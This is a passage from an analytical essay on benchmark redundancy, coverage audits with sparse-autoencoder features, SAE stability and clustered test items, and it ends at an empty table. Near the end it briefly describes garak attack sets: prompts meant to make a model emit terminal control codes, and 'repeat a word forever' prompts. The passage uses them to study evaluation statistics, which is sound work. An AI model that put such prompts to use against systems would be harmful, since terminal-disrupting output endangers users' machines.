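Dividing by the number of features gives more varied benchmarks lower redundancy scores, even when their coverage curves are identical. Suppose two benchmarks have 1,000 items each and their coverage grows steadily with every item, but one activates 1,000 features in total and the other 2,000. Their coverage curves are the same because coverage is measured as a share of each benchmark's own total, but the first has a redundancy score of about 0.5 and the second about 0.25.

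### The counterpart from results

The team's other measure uses only models' scores. It compares the order of the models on a subset with their order on the full benchmark, using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

With 26 models there are 325 pairs, and a tau of 0.8 means that 90% of them keep their order. Averaging tau over random subsets of $n$ items gives $\tau_n$, and averaging again over all sizes gives the *performance-based redundancy*:

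$$R(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tau_n$$

A benchmark scores high on this measure if small random subsets of it rank models almost the same way the full benchmark does. The measure needs results from many models, as do the effective dimension that Sha and Zhao use and the ranking redundancy of Wang and colleagues.

The team calculated it for 26 pretraining checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved after different amounts of training or trained on different mixtures of data. The 17 benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming, several languages, and reasoning from material in the prompt. Feature redundancy and performance-based redundancy had a rank correlation of about 0.85 across these benchmarks.

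The match is striking because the feature formula doesn't use any model's answers, but the sample is small. For 17 independent benchmarks, a 95% confidence interval around 0.85 would run from about 0.62 to 0.94. These benchmarks are not independent, since MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU, MMLU-Pro is a harder version, and MMMLU is a set of translations.

The team cautions that a highly redundant benchmark can still be good, because similar items can reduce the noise in a score or cover a narrow field thoroughly. The measure is meant for developers who need to rank checkpoints often and would accept slightly less reliable rankings at a much lower cost.

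### Benchmark size as a rival explanation

The feature formula can be rewritten as the average coverage multiplied by the number of items per feature:

$$\hat{R}(D) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}c_n\right)\times\frac{N}{|F(D)|}$$

The number of items, $N$, now appears explicitly. As a benchmark grows, its new items mostly activate features that earlier items already activated, so $N$ rises faster than $|F(D)|$. Suppose every item activates 50 features at random from a pool of 5,000. A benchmark of 1,000 such items would score about 0.18, and one of 10,000 would score 1.98, even though their items are of the same kind.

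Performance-based redundancy also tends to rise with size, because the accuracy of a random subset depends mainly on how many items it has and much less on what share of the benchmark they make up. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, derive the error of scores estimated from $k$ of $N$ items. It is proportional to

$$c(k) = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}$$

For a 10% subset, this factor is 0.095 if the benchmark has 1,000 items and 0.030 if it has 10,000. Smaller errors leave fewer models in the wrong order, so the longer benchmark looks more redundant.

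Measured errors follow the same pattern. When Wang and colleagues predicted models' full scores from 100 random items, the error was 2.85 points on GSM8K, where 100 items is about 8% of the test, and 2.29 points on MMLU, where it is less than 1%.

Both of the Qwen team's measures would therefore tend to rank long benchmarks above short ones, even if the features contained no information about the items. Ranking the 17 benchmarks by length alone would show how well length predicts performance-based redundancy, but *Qwen-Scope* reports no such comparison.

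It mentions two exceptions to the pattern that larger benchmarks are more redundant. GSM8K, with 1,319 items, is more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000, on both measures, and SuperGPQA has relatively low redundancy despite its 26,529 questions. Size therefore isn't the whole explanation, but it could still be most of it. If ordering all 17 benchmarks by size also ordered them by redundancy, except for one that belonged ten places lower, the rank correlation would still be 0.87.

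The 0.85 figure would still be correct even if benchmark size explained it, since developers can discard a larger share of a long benchmark without changing the ranking much. But they can count the items without an SAE, so the features are useful only if they improve on the count. Drawing the same number of items from every benchmark before calculating either measure would show whether they do.

### What the 26 checkpoints can reveal

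How many items it takes to rank models depends on how different the models are. Suppose one model solves 60% of a large benchmark and another solves 40%, and their errors are unrelated. About 33 random items are enough to rank them correctly 95% of the time. On the same benchmark, with the same feature redundancy, it takes about 3,400 items if the models solve 52% and 50%.

Checkpoints from different stages of training probably resemble the first pair more than the second, because later checkpoints tend to be better at everything. Competing models are often much closer in ability. If a benchmark is too hard for all the checkpoints, their ranking would be mostly noise, which would also make redundancy look low. This might partly explain SuperGPQA's result, since the benchmark covers 285 graduate disciplines.

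All the checkpoints also come from one developer. Ling and colleagues point out that models with similar designs and overlapping training data tend to succeed and fail on the same items. A subset that separates an early Qwen checkpoint from a late one may not separate a Qwen model from a Google or Anthropic model, which could have different strengths.

The release has 544 SAEs, two for each of the 272 layers in seven models, and the benchmark analysis doesn't identify which ones it used. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 0.85 is typical or depends on one favourable layer.

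### Overlap between two benchmarks

The Qwen team illustrates redundancy with two word problems. One, from GSM8K, lists spools of thread in four colours and asks what percentage are blue. The other, from MATH, lists pairs of socks in three colours and asks what percentage are red. Both require adding the counts, dividing and converting to a percentage. If features capture that shared structure, the two benchmarks should have features in common.

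To measure this, the team calculates the share of one benchmark's features that another also activates:

$$\text{overlap}(D_1, D_2) = \frac{|F(D_1)\cap F(D_2)|}{|F(D_1)|}$$

MATH activates 63% of GSM8K's features, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. Both percentages count the same shared features, so MATH must have about six times as many features as GSM8K. The team concludes that competition mathematics largely contains elementary mathematics, but not the other way round.

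That is plausible, though the size of the test sets matters here as well. MATH's standard test set has 5,000 problems, nearly four times as many as GSM8K, and more problems will activate more features. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem when they compared the text of 89 benchmarks in *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*. For each pair of benchmarks, they drew equal numbers of questions from both, measured the similarity, and averaged it over 1,000 draws. The Qwen team doesn't describe adjusting for size when measuring feature overlap.

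The 63% also needs a baseline. If MATH activated 60% of the whole dictionary, it would activate about 60% of any random set of features. Measuring GSM8K's overlap with an unrelated benchmark of the same size as MATH would show how much of the 63% is due to mathematics.

#### Overlap and similar scores

To compare overlap with results, the team needed one figure for each pair, so it divided by the smaller of the two feature sets:

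$$\text{overlap}_{\min}(D_1, D_2) = \frac{|F(D_1)\cap F(D_2)|}{\min(|F(D_1)|, |F(D_2)|)}$$

The feature overlap between GSM8K and MATH is again 0.63. To compare results, the team used the correlation between the models' scores on the two benchmarks. Across all 28 pairs of the eight benchmarks, pairs with more features in common tended to have more strongly correlated scores, with a correlation of 0.684 between the two measures.

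The team suspected that general ability was hiding part of the relationship. GSM8K scores correlated strongly with scores on many other benchmarks, including some that shared few features with GSM8K. This would happen if all scores rose with training.

High correlations are common in other collections of scores too. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), 127 of 132 benchmarks had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with at least one other benchmark.

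The team's remedy was a partial correlation, which estimates how similar the scores on benchmarks $i$ and $j$ would be among models with the same score on MMLU, $m$:

$$\rho_{ij\cdot m} = \frac{\rho_{ij} - \rho_{im}\,\rho_{jm}}{\sqrt{1-\rho_{im}^2}\,\sqrt{1-\rho_{jm}^2}}$$

Suppose two benchmarks each correlate at 0.90 with MMLU. General ability alone would give them a correlation of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 with each other. If their actual correlation is 0.81, the partial correlation is 0. If it is 0.90, the partial correlation is 0.47, which suggests that they share something besides general ability.

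| Correlation between feature overlap and similarity of scores | Without control | Controlling for MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson (uses the values) | 0.684 | 0.755 |
| Spearman (uses the ranks) | 0.607 | 0.713 |

These results are better evidence for features than the 0.85 is, because the relationship remains after the control removes an important alternative explanation. The increase may be due to chance. Even if the 28 pairs were independent, the 95% interval around 0.684 would run from about 0.42 to 0.84, which includes 0.755. The pairs are not independent, because each benchmark appears in seven of them, so one unusual benchmark can affect a quarter of the data.

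MMLU is also an imperfect measure of general ability, because controlling for MMLU scores may remove some of the subject knowledge that two other benchmarks share. Factors other than general ability could also make unrelated benchmarks look alike.

#### Question format

Wu and colleagues tested 32 models and found that benchmarks with the same question format or from the same family often had similar scores. For example, scores on MMLU's history questions resembled scores on its chemistry questions more than they resembled scores on another history benchmark. Correlations within a format or family were around 0.8.

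Features at the last token could easily reflect a benchmark's format. If every item ends with a list of options and the word "Answer", the last token is the same each time, and some of the active features will probably be about the layout. Two programming benchmarks that end the same way would then share features, and might also have similar results, even if those features didn't represent any programming skill. The Qwen team found that its three programming benchmarks formed a cluster, which could be explained by either a shared format or shared programming skills.

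There is independent reason to doubt that features are small capabilities. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that seemed to be about reasoning and found that particular words or short stretches of context explained the vast majority of them. It found no genuine reasoning features with any of its three methods for choosing candidates.

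To help separate format from content, researchers could rewrite the same items with different endings and measure the overlap again. They could also count features at every token, as the Qwen team does when it uses features to detect toxic text. If the pattern of overlaps persisted, format would be a much less likely explanation.

### Can a suite with MATH do without GSM8K?

The Qwen team suggests that a suite containing MATH can drop GSM8K "with little loss of discriminative information", because MATH activates 63% of GSM8K's features. But the suite would then lose the other 37%, unless another benchmark in the suite activates them. If features really are small capabilities, the suite would stop testing more than a third of the capabilities that GSM8K tests.

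The missing features may be about shopping, names and spools of thread, in which case losing them would do no harm. Checking this would require reading their labels and some of the items. But if many of the missing features are irrelevant to mathematics, many of the shared 63% might be too, and the overlap would be weaker evidence that MATH tests the same skills.

Even two benchmarks with completely overlapping features can give different results, because they can require the same skills at different levels of difficulty. Among models as weak at MATH as Gemma 2 2B, differences in MATH scores are mostly noise, but an easier test may still distinguish the models. This is a particular concern for the Qwen team's intended use, because early checkpoints are often weak. GSM8K, meanwhile, may be too easy to distinguish the strongest current models.

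Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, found evidence that keeping more benchmarks is useful. They combined developer-reported model scores into one overall ranking and tested how well it predicted rankings on held-out benchmarks. Using all eligible benchmarks instead of a chosen ten raised the average rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839. The experiment didn't specifically add near-duplicates, so it doesn't show that GSM8K is worth keeping. Comparing model rankings with and without GSM8K would test that directly, but the Qwen team doesn't report having done so.

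### Other tests of content against results

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the Qwen team's analysis with SAE features. Several studies have examined similar questions using embeddings, with mixed results.

The closest test of this is an experiment that Lin and Lin ran on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks. They embedded the tasks' official names and descriptions, then checked whether tasks with similar descriptions had similar results across 30 model configurations. For each pair of tasks, they estimated general ability without using either task, learned from other model families how scores rise with ability, and removed that trend from the results. Across 8,099 pairs, the association between similar descriptions and similar results was 0.014, with an interval from −0.028 to 0.061.

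The thousands of pairs are not independent, because many share a benchmark. The test therefore shuffled whole tasks, so that each task's pairs moved together. About half of the shuffles produced an association at least as large as the real one (p = 0.50).

This test is better controlled than the Qwen team's, but it uses short descriptions rather than features of the items, and descriptions may be too crude. When Lin and Lin separately looked for parts of BIG-bench tasks that reused the same inputs, the description embeddings were worse at finding them than a comparison of character sequences. The models were also from BIG-bench's original release in 2022, and noisy scores from weak models could have hidden a small effect.

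The findings for single items are similar. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) compared the similarity of prompts with the similarity of models' results on four benchmarks, using 8 to 14 models for each. It concluded that similar meaning could explain some of the similarity in results, but that common points of failure were the more likely source.

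Other results are more favourable to content. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, used embeddings of prompts and their reference answers to choose between 70 and 200 items from a suite of 35 benchmarks. Their method looks for a subset $A$ that leaves every item in the full suite $V$ close to something in the subset. If $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between items $i$ and $j$, it maximises

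$$f(A) = \sum_{i \in V}\max_{j \in A} w_{ij}$$

Across 18 models from seven families, these subsets preserved scores better than those from twelve other methods, including some that used models' results. The range of models makes this result important to weigh against Lin and Lin's finding.

However, Yao and colleagues' result supports a looser claim than that shared features predict shared results. They attribute their success to covering the whole suite, whereas methods based on scores tended to choose many items from one benchmark. Embeddings can spread a selection over programming, mathematics and general knowledge without revealing which two mathematics problems will have the same results. The method also used some model results, because the team tuned one of its settings on 12 of the 18 models at a time.

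How much a dataset's content helps predict results may depend on the field. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), choosing language datasets by their descriptions preserved model rankings substantially better than choosing at random, especially when few were chosen. For time-series datasets, the differences between methods were small and within the margin of error.

### What a decisive replication would need

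A replication should start with the same number of items from every benchmark and report how well benchmark size predicts the results on the full versions. It should use models from several developers, including some of similar overall ability, and estimate general ability from benchmarks outside the pair being compared. Shuffling whole benchmarks, as Lin and Lin shuffled tasks, would give a realistic margin of error, but it would not be very informative with only eight benchmarks.

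The researchers should choose the SAE, layer and pooling rule before they see any scores, or report the results for every choice they tried. They should also test other methods on the same task, such as ordinary embeddings or a language model's descriptions of the required skills. If these methods predict similar results as well as shared features do, the relationship is real but features aren't needed to find it.

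Repeating the analysis with features from different companies' models would show whether the overlaps depend on which model supplies the features. Matching features one by one across models would be unreliable. In *SharedSAE* (2026), the best matches between separately trained SAEs for different models had a median correlation of only 0.45, against 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts. A dictionary trained jointly on several models reached 0.79. But researchers could avoid matching by calculating the overlap between GSM8K and MATH within each model's dictionary and comparing the percentages.

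In the most useful test, researchers would first predict, from features alone, which benchmarks a suite could drop and which it should keep. They would then run new models on the full suite and check whether removing the benchmarks they had marked as droppable changed the rankings less than removing others of the same size and difficulty.

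## Whether features are stable and complete enough to show that something is missing

A feature may never activate on a benchmark because no item contains the concept, or because the SAE fails to detect a concept that is there. The audit also cannot list a concept that has no feature. A claim that a test set lacks something therefore depends on which concepts the SAE has features for and how reliably those features detect them.

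### Do two trainings find the same features?

SAE training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched the features of one SAE one-to-one with those of another, making the total similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match in the encoder and the decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

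Two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two larger SAEs for Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. When nine SAEs for Pythia were compared, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activations well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters in the middle of a word. An auditor using the first SAE could discover that a law exam contains no such citations, but an auditor using the second might never think to check for them.

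The gaps an audit finds can depend on the seed used to train the SAE. Suppose a benchmark's only items about sport are reports of football matches. An SAE trained with one seed might divide writing about sport into football and rugby, while an SAE trained with another might divide it into match reports and interviews. An audit using the first SAE would list rugby as missing, and an audit using the second would list interviews. Both audits would be correct but incomplete.

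*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* is more reassuring. Its main experiment trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear under another seed. The average was about 0.75, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller dictionaries.

The unstable features contributed little to reconstruction, and many responded only to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. The unstable features from different seeds covered much the same region of the activation space, but each SAE divided it differently.

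An auditor could therefore keep only the features that recur across several SAEs and lose little of the signal. This is less reassuring for claims about absence, because lists of missing features probably contain more than their share of unstable ones. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and a benchmark is more likely to miss a rare feature. A figure such as "30% of features missing" also counts a feature for a word fragment the same as a feature for legal obligation.

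#### How much does more training data help?

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs need as much data as developers usually give them. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million for the same number of steps. For Gemma 2 2B, they counted shared features by the same rule as Paulo and Belrose. The designs included a standard SAE and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest feature values across a whole batch of tokens.

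| Training tokens | Features shared with the 500-million-token SAE, BatchTopK | Features shared, standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the 500-million-token level with far less data. An SAE can therefore look fully trained by this usual measure while its features are still changing. In one moderately similar pair of features, the one from the smaller run responded to medical words, particularly about cancer, while the other responded to mathematical expressions and code.

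The study didn't test whether two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would agree. In two of its three published examples, the matching features have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random seed. If they did, SAEs with different seeds might agree even less than these do.

More data alone may not make features match across training runs. Ghosh and colleagues prove that features will match with enough data if, among other conditions, the training objective has essentially one best dictionary and training finds it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would produce approximately the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its entries. It argues that several common design choices, including requiring feature values to be nonnegative,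 make identifiability hard to establish.

### How an SAE can rebuild activations without finding their features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to say how many an SAE has missed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by making artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct total number of features and set them to use the correct number at a time.

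In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared up to 20,000 times as often as the rarest. Reconstructions from all four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, while a top-k SAE recovered 43%.

Frequency is part of the explanation. With the probabilities in this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, so an SAE can do well by learning those and ignoring the rest. Almost all the features the SAEs recovered were common.

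The other part is overlap. An SAE could exactly rebuild a point one step north and one step east of the origin with a single "north-east" feature, without learning either of the original directions. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many different combinations come close to the same point. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. The top-k SAE recovered 99.9%, so failure isn't inevitable.

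These results are worrying for coverage audits, which are most useful for finding rare concepts that nobody thought to check. If real dictionaries behave similarly, they contain the common concepts but lack many of the rare ones, so auditors would not notice when those rare concepts are missing from a benchmark. However, real features may not resemble independent random directions. *SynthSAEBench* uses larger artificial datasets with correlated and hierarchical features, and also finds that good reconstruction does not guarantee good features.

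#### Comparisons with partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B while restricting how part of each SAE could learn. They froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder's in another. In a third, they let the decoder's directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher. They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on four standard measures.

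| Measure | Partly random baseline | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well labels predict activations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The baselines are not wholly random, because training still adjusts the rest of the SAE. Still, the differences are small, so a convincing label is poor evidence that a feature is one of the model's own concepts. This is a serious problem for the case for measuring coverage with the tested model's features, which assumes that a feature that is inactive on the benchmark is something the model represents and the benchmark leaves out.

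A partly random feature direction matters less to an auditor who only wants to describe the text, because the feature can still help to find recipes if it responds reliably to them. But the auditor can claim that a benchmark contains *no* recipes only if the feature responds to nearly all recipes.

### Feature absorption

A feature can also fail to activate on a concept it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. This is called *feature absorption*. Paulo and Belrose give an example from earlier research in which an SAE has a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion". The general feature should activate on "lion" but may not.

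This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation at "lion" is $u + v$, where $u$ represents starting with L, $v$ represents the animal, and the two are perpendicular unit vectors. Two separate features can rebuild it with a value of 1 each, so the penalty applies to a total of 2. One feature that points along $u + v$ can rebuild it equally accurately with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Because this gives a smaller penalty, training favours a "lion" feature that includes the initial L. The general "starts with L" feature then stays active only on L-words that have no feature of their own.

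Every item in a spelling test on "lion", "lemon" and "lamp" involves a word starting with L. But if each word's own feature has absorbed the initial letter in this way, the feature for words starting with L will have zero coverage.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that absorption follows from the training objective. In an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another one is. A "lion" feature would be active only when a "starts with L" feature was, so the SAE cannot keep both in their natural form. The proof concerns an idealised SAE with a penalty on the sum of its feature values, and other designs may behave differently. Ghosh and colleagues found that more training data did not reliably reduce absorption.

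A related effect, *feature splitting*, makes the number of missing features depend on the size of the SAE's dictionary. Dorrell describes a small SAE with one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. Larger SAEs replaced it with separate features for digits, letters and ASCII characters (a standard set of text characters) in base64. Suppose a benchmark activated only the digits feature. An audit with a larger SAE would report one covered feature and two missing ones, while an audit with the small SAE could find base64 covered.

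Absorption might explain some of the odder results from Competency Gaps. Using Gemma's dictionary, the paper reports that the ten-benchmark suite lacks "questions and references to uncertainty or confusion", though much of the suite consists of questions. It also reports that LogicBench lacks "phrases that indicate conditions or states related to certainty or necessity". The labels may instead be too broad. Bohacek and colleagues did not investigate which explanation is right.

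A simple check would catch many of these errors. Before reporting that MATH contains no trigonometry, an auditor could run a trigonometry textbook through the SAE. If the trigonometry feature does not activate there either, its inactivity on MATH is not evidence that the benchmark lacks trigonometry. The control texts should resemble the benchmark's items, because a feature may detect a concept in one setting and miss it in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that features for whether a question can be answered worked inconsistently on new kinds of question.

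### Can quality scores identify a better dictionary?

Choosing the SAE that scores best on SAEBench, the standard suite of quality tests, may not avoid these problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examines six of the suite's tests and recommends abandoning two.

Two tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to measure whether switching off a few features removes one concept and leaves others alone. At some settings, scores on these tests got worse as an SAE trained. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for artificial data by giving it the true features. On one of the tests, Spurious Correlation Removal, this SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs.

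The other tests did better but still often failed to separate similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those were basic measures of reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each seed.

The most reliable test measures how well a few features can detect a known concept, using 113 datasets. A similar test on artificial data had a further weakness, because it barely distinguished between good and bad dictionaries. Almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity of their dictionaries to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. The audit did not include SAEBench's test for absorption, which would be particularly relevant to claims about missing concepts.

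Chanin also summarises *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues. It compared concept detectors built from SAE features with logistic regression, a simple, long-established method. The SAE detectors did worse overall, including when there were few labelled examples, when those examples contained errors, and when the test data differed from the training data.

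If an auditor already suspects that a benchmark lacks trigonometry and has some labelled examples, an ordinary classifier is probably the better way to check. SAE features seem more useful for suggesting gaps nobody has thought of, as they did with the Cuban Missile Crisis in MMLU.

### The robustness tests of Competency Gaps

Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge the mixed evidence on stability, and they answer it with three tests.

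Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the items in every benchmark. The standard deviation was 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. For Gemma, the figures were 0.012 and 0.011. The results therefore don't depend on a handful of items.

These figures understate how much the results would vary with new items. For a simple average, dropping a random 20% of the items produces about half as much variation as drawing a new sample of the original size. Doubling the Llama figures gives roughly 0.03 and 0.05, which are still small.

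The more important limit is that all 100 reruns used the same dictionary. They could not reveal that another seed would have produced different features, or that a general feature had lost its work to specific ones. They also can't test an absence, because a feature that is silent on every item will be silent on any selection of them. (The team counts a feature as missing from the suite when its average coverage is below a small threshold, so some of the 314 missing features may be faintly active.)

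In the second test, the team removed the 100 items most associated with the 100 features with the highest performance, and the median performance figure fell by 0.6%. When they did the same for the 100 features with the lowest performance, it rose by 1.3%. Each removal took out less than 1% of the data. They conclude that the method identifies meaningful information about concepts.

That conclusion is too strong. A feature has high performance because the model correctly answered the items that activate it, so removing those items removes right answers and should lower the median. The same would happen if the labels were wrong or the features had no meaning. Running the test with one of Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs would show how much of the effect depends on learned features. The test also can't show whether a concept is missing, because it only measures performance.

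Only the third test changes the dictionary, by repeating the Llama analysis with Gemma's activations and SAE. Bohacek and colleagues present pairs of features with similar themes, such as Llama's "Discussions of factual accuracy and consistency checking" and Gemma's "Terms related to correctness and accuracy in responses or answers", which both had very low coverage. This is evidence that some broad findings hold when the SAE changes.

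The evidence would be more convincing if the team had measured how often such pairs occur by chance. The lowest tenth of Gemma's dictionary contains about 1,600 features, and the lowest tenth of Llama's several thousand. Anyone looking for similar themes in two lists that long will find some. In a fairer test, a judge would match low-coverage Llama features with low-coverage Gemma features, and then with the same number of randomly chosen Gemma features.

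The published examples of features missing from the whole suite agree much less between the two models. For Llama, they include the assistant explaining its limitations and the classification of regulations. For Gemma, they include programming syntax, academic citations and repeated characters. These are only a few examples from longer lists, but they don't suggest that using the two dictionaries would reveal the same gaps.

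### The influence of the SAE's training data

Differences in training data may partly explain this difference. Goodfire trained its Llama SAE on the chatbot conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M because, according to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, that collection produced the most effective features for chat applications. Google trained its Gemma SAEs on text like that used to pretrain language models, most of which is not conversation with an assistant.

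*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows how much the choice of training data can matter. The researchers trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same settings and 400 million tokens each. One used data from LMSYS-Chat-1M and the other from the Pile, a large collection of mostly non-chat text. The researchers then looked for features related to refusal, using the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions as a reference.

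The chat-trained SAE had a feature that was active just before the model refused a harmful request. A single feature from this SAE approximated the reference direction at least as well as 32 features from the Pile-trained SAE. One of the three Pile features most involved in that direction was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The researchers suggest that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE to use one of its 32,768 features for them.

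An SAE trained with chat data on the base model, before chat training, captured the refusal direction better than an SAE trained with the Pile on the chat model. The training data therefore mattered more than which version of the model supplied the activations. These results are preliminary because they come from one small model, with one SAE for each combination of model version and dataset.

If the same holds for larger models, an audit with a web-trained SAE might never report refusal as missing, because its dictionary would have no clear feature for it. The finding that benchmarks neglect the assistant's refusals and explanations therefore depends partly on the SAE having been trained on chat logs. The gap is real, since none of the ten benchmarks tests polite refusal, but its prominence in the results depends on how many features the dictionary has for such behaviour. An audit with an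 SAE trained on court records might have ranked legal procedure as the largest gap.

Each SAE also explained less of the variance on unfamiliar text. Both explained 81% on the kind of text they were trained on, but the chat-trained SAE explained only 74% on the Pile, and the Pile-trained SAE 75% on chats. Dorrell found a similar pattern in the relationships between features. Real SAEs met the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their own training data, but failed them increasingly as the test data became less similar. Exam questions and news articles differ considerably from chatbot conversations, so silent features in Goodfire's SAE need more checking on such text than on chat logs.

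Counting how many of all Llama features concern the assistant would help to separate the benchmarks' effect on which features are missing from the dictionary's. If 20% of all features concerned the assistant, we would expect about 63 of the 314 missing ones to concern it even if the benchmarks missed features at random. Only a larger number would suggest that the benchmarks neglect this subject in particular. Bohacek and colleagues do not report this comparison, though anyone with the feature labels could make it.

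## Whether repeated and spurious items distort scores

Suppose a test of 100 arithmetic questions consists of ten word problems, each repeated ten times with new names and numbers. A model that can solve seven of the ten will score about 70%. The usual formula for 100 questions gives a margin of error of about 9 points, but with only ten different problems the margin is closer to 28.

Repeated items make a score look more certain than it is. They can also shift the score if a model does unusually well or badly on the kind of item that repeats. A *spurious cue* is a property that correlates with the right answer but is not part of what the benchmark is meant to measure, such as the length of the options. A model can use the cue to score well without the ability being tested, and the margin of error will not show this. The two problems need different evidence, and text analysis alone cannot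 establish either.

### Measuring how clustered the items are

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for repetition in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. They embedded the prompts and calculated the *Hopkins statistic*, which dates from a 1954 study of how plants are spread over the ground. It has three steps:

1. Pick $m$ embeddings at random and measure the distance $w$ from each to its nearest neighbour in the benchmark.
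2. Scatter $m$ artificial points at random over the same region and measure the distance $u$ from each to the nearest real embedding.
3. Compare the two sets of distances:

$$H = \frac{\sum_k u_k}{\sum_k u_k + \sum_k w_k}$$

If the items are spread evenly, the two kinds of distance are similar and $H$ is about 0.5. If the items are bunched, they have close neighbours while the artificial points mostly land in the gaps, so $H$ is higher. For example, if two real items are 0.2 and 0.3 from their neighbours and two artificial points are 0.7 and 0.8 from theirs, $H$ is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75.

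The 15 values ranged from 0.609, for the copyright prompts in HarmBench (a set of harmful requests), to 0.896, for MMLU's world history questions. The value for GSM8K was 0.707.

These figures are weaker evidence of repetition than they seem, because the statistic compares the questions with random points. Text embeddings occupy only a small part of the embedding space, so random points tend to land far from any text, and almost any collection of English questions would probably score above 0.5. Calculating the statistic for an equally large set of unrelated questions would give a fairer baseline.

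### Correcting a score for similar prompts

Llewellyn and colleagues then built a statistical model that groups similar prompts and counts each group once. It works as follows:

1. Draw a possible number of groups, $S$, from a starting distribution centred on about half the number of prompts.
2. Sort the prompts into $S$ groups by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
3. Assume that the model under test has the same chance of success, $p_k$, on every prompt in group $k$, and estimate that chance from the group's results.
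4. Average the groups' chances, giving each group equal weight:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} p_k$$

5. Repeat this 10,000 times. In the final estimate, give more weight to the groupings that explain the results best.

If an attack succeeds on eight near-identical prompts and fails on two others that resemble neither the eight nor each other, the ordinary success rate is 80%. Treating the eight as one group and each of the other two as its own group, the average success rate across the three groups is about 33%. The full model gives a slightly higher figure because its starting assumptions pull extreme estimates towards the middle.

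The team applied the correction to four sets of attacks from garak, each with 36 to 64 prompts, and ran each set 25 times. The two models tested, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, are small and old. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on two of the sets, with 95% intervals for the ordinary method and the corresponding Bayesian intervals for the others. The prompts in the first set are meant to make a model produce control codes that can disrupt a computer terminal. Those in the second are instructions to repeat a word forever, which can make a model start producing other text.

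| Attack set | Model | Ordinary average | Bayesian, every prompt separate | Bayesian, similar prompts grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
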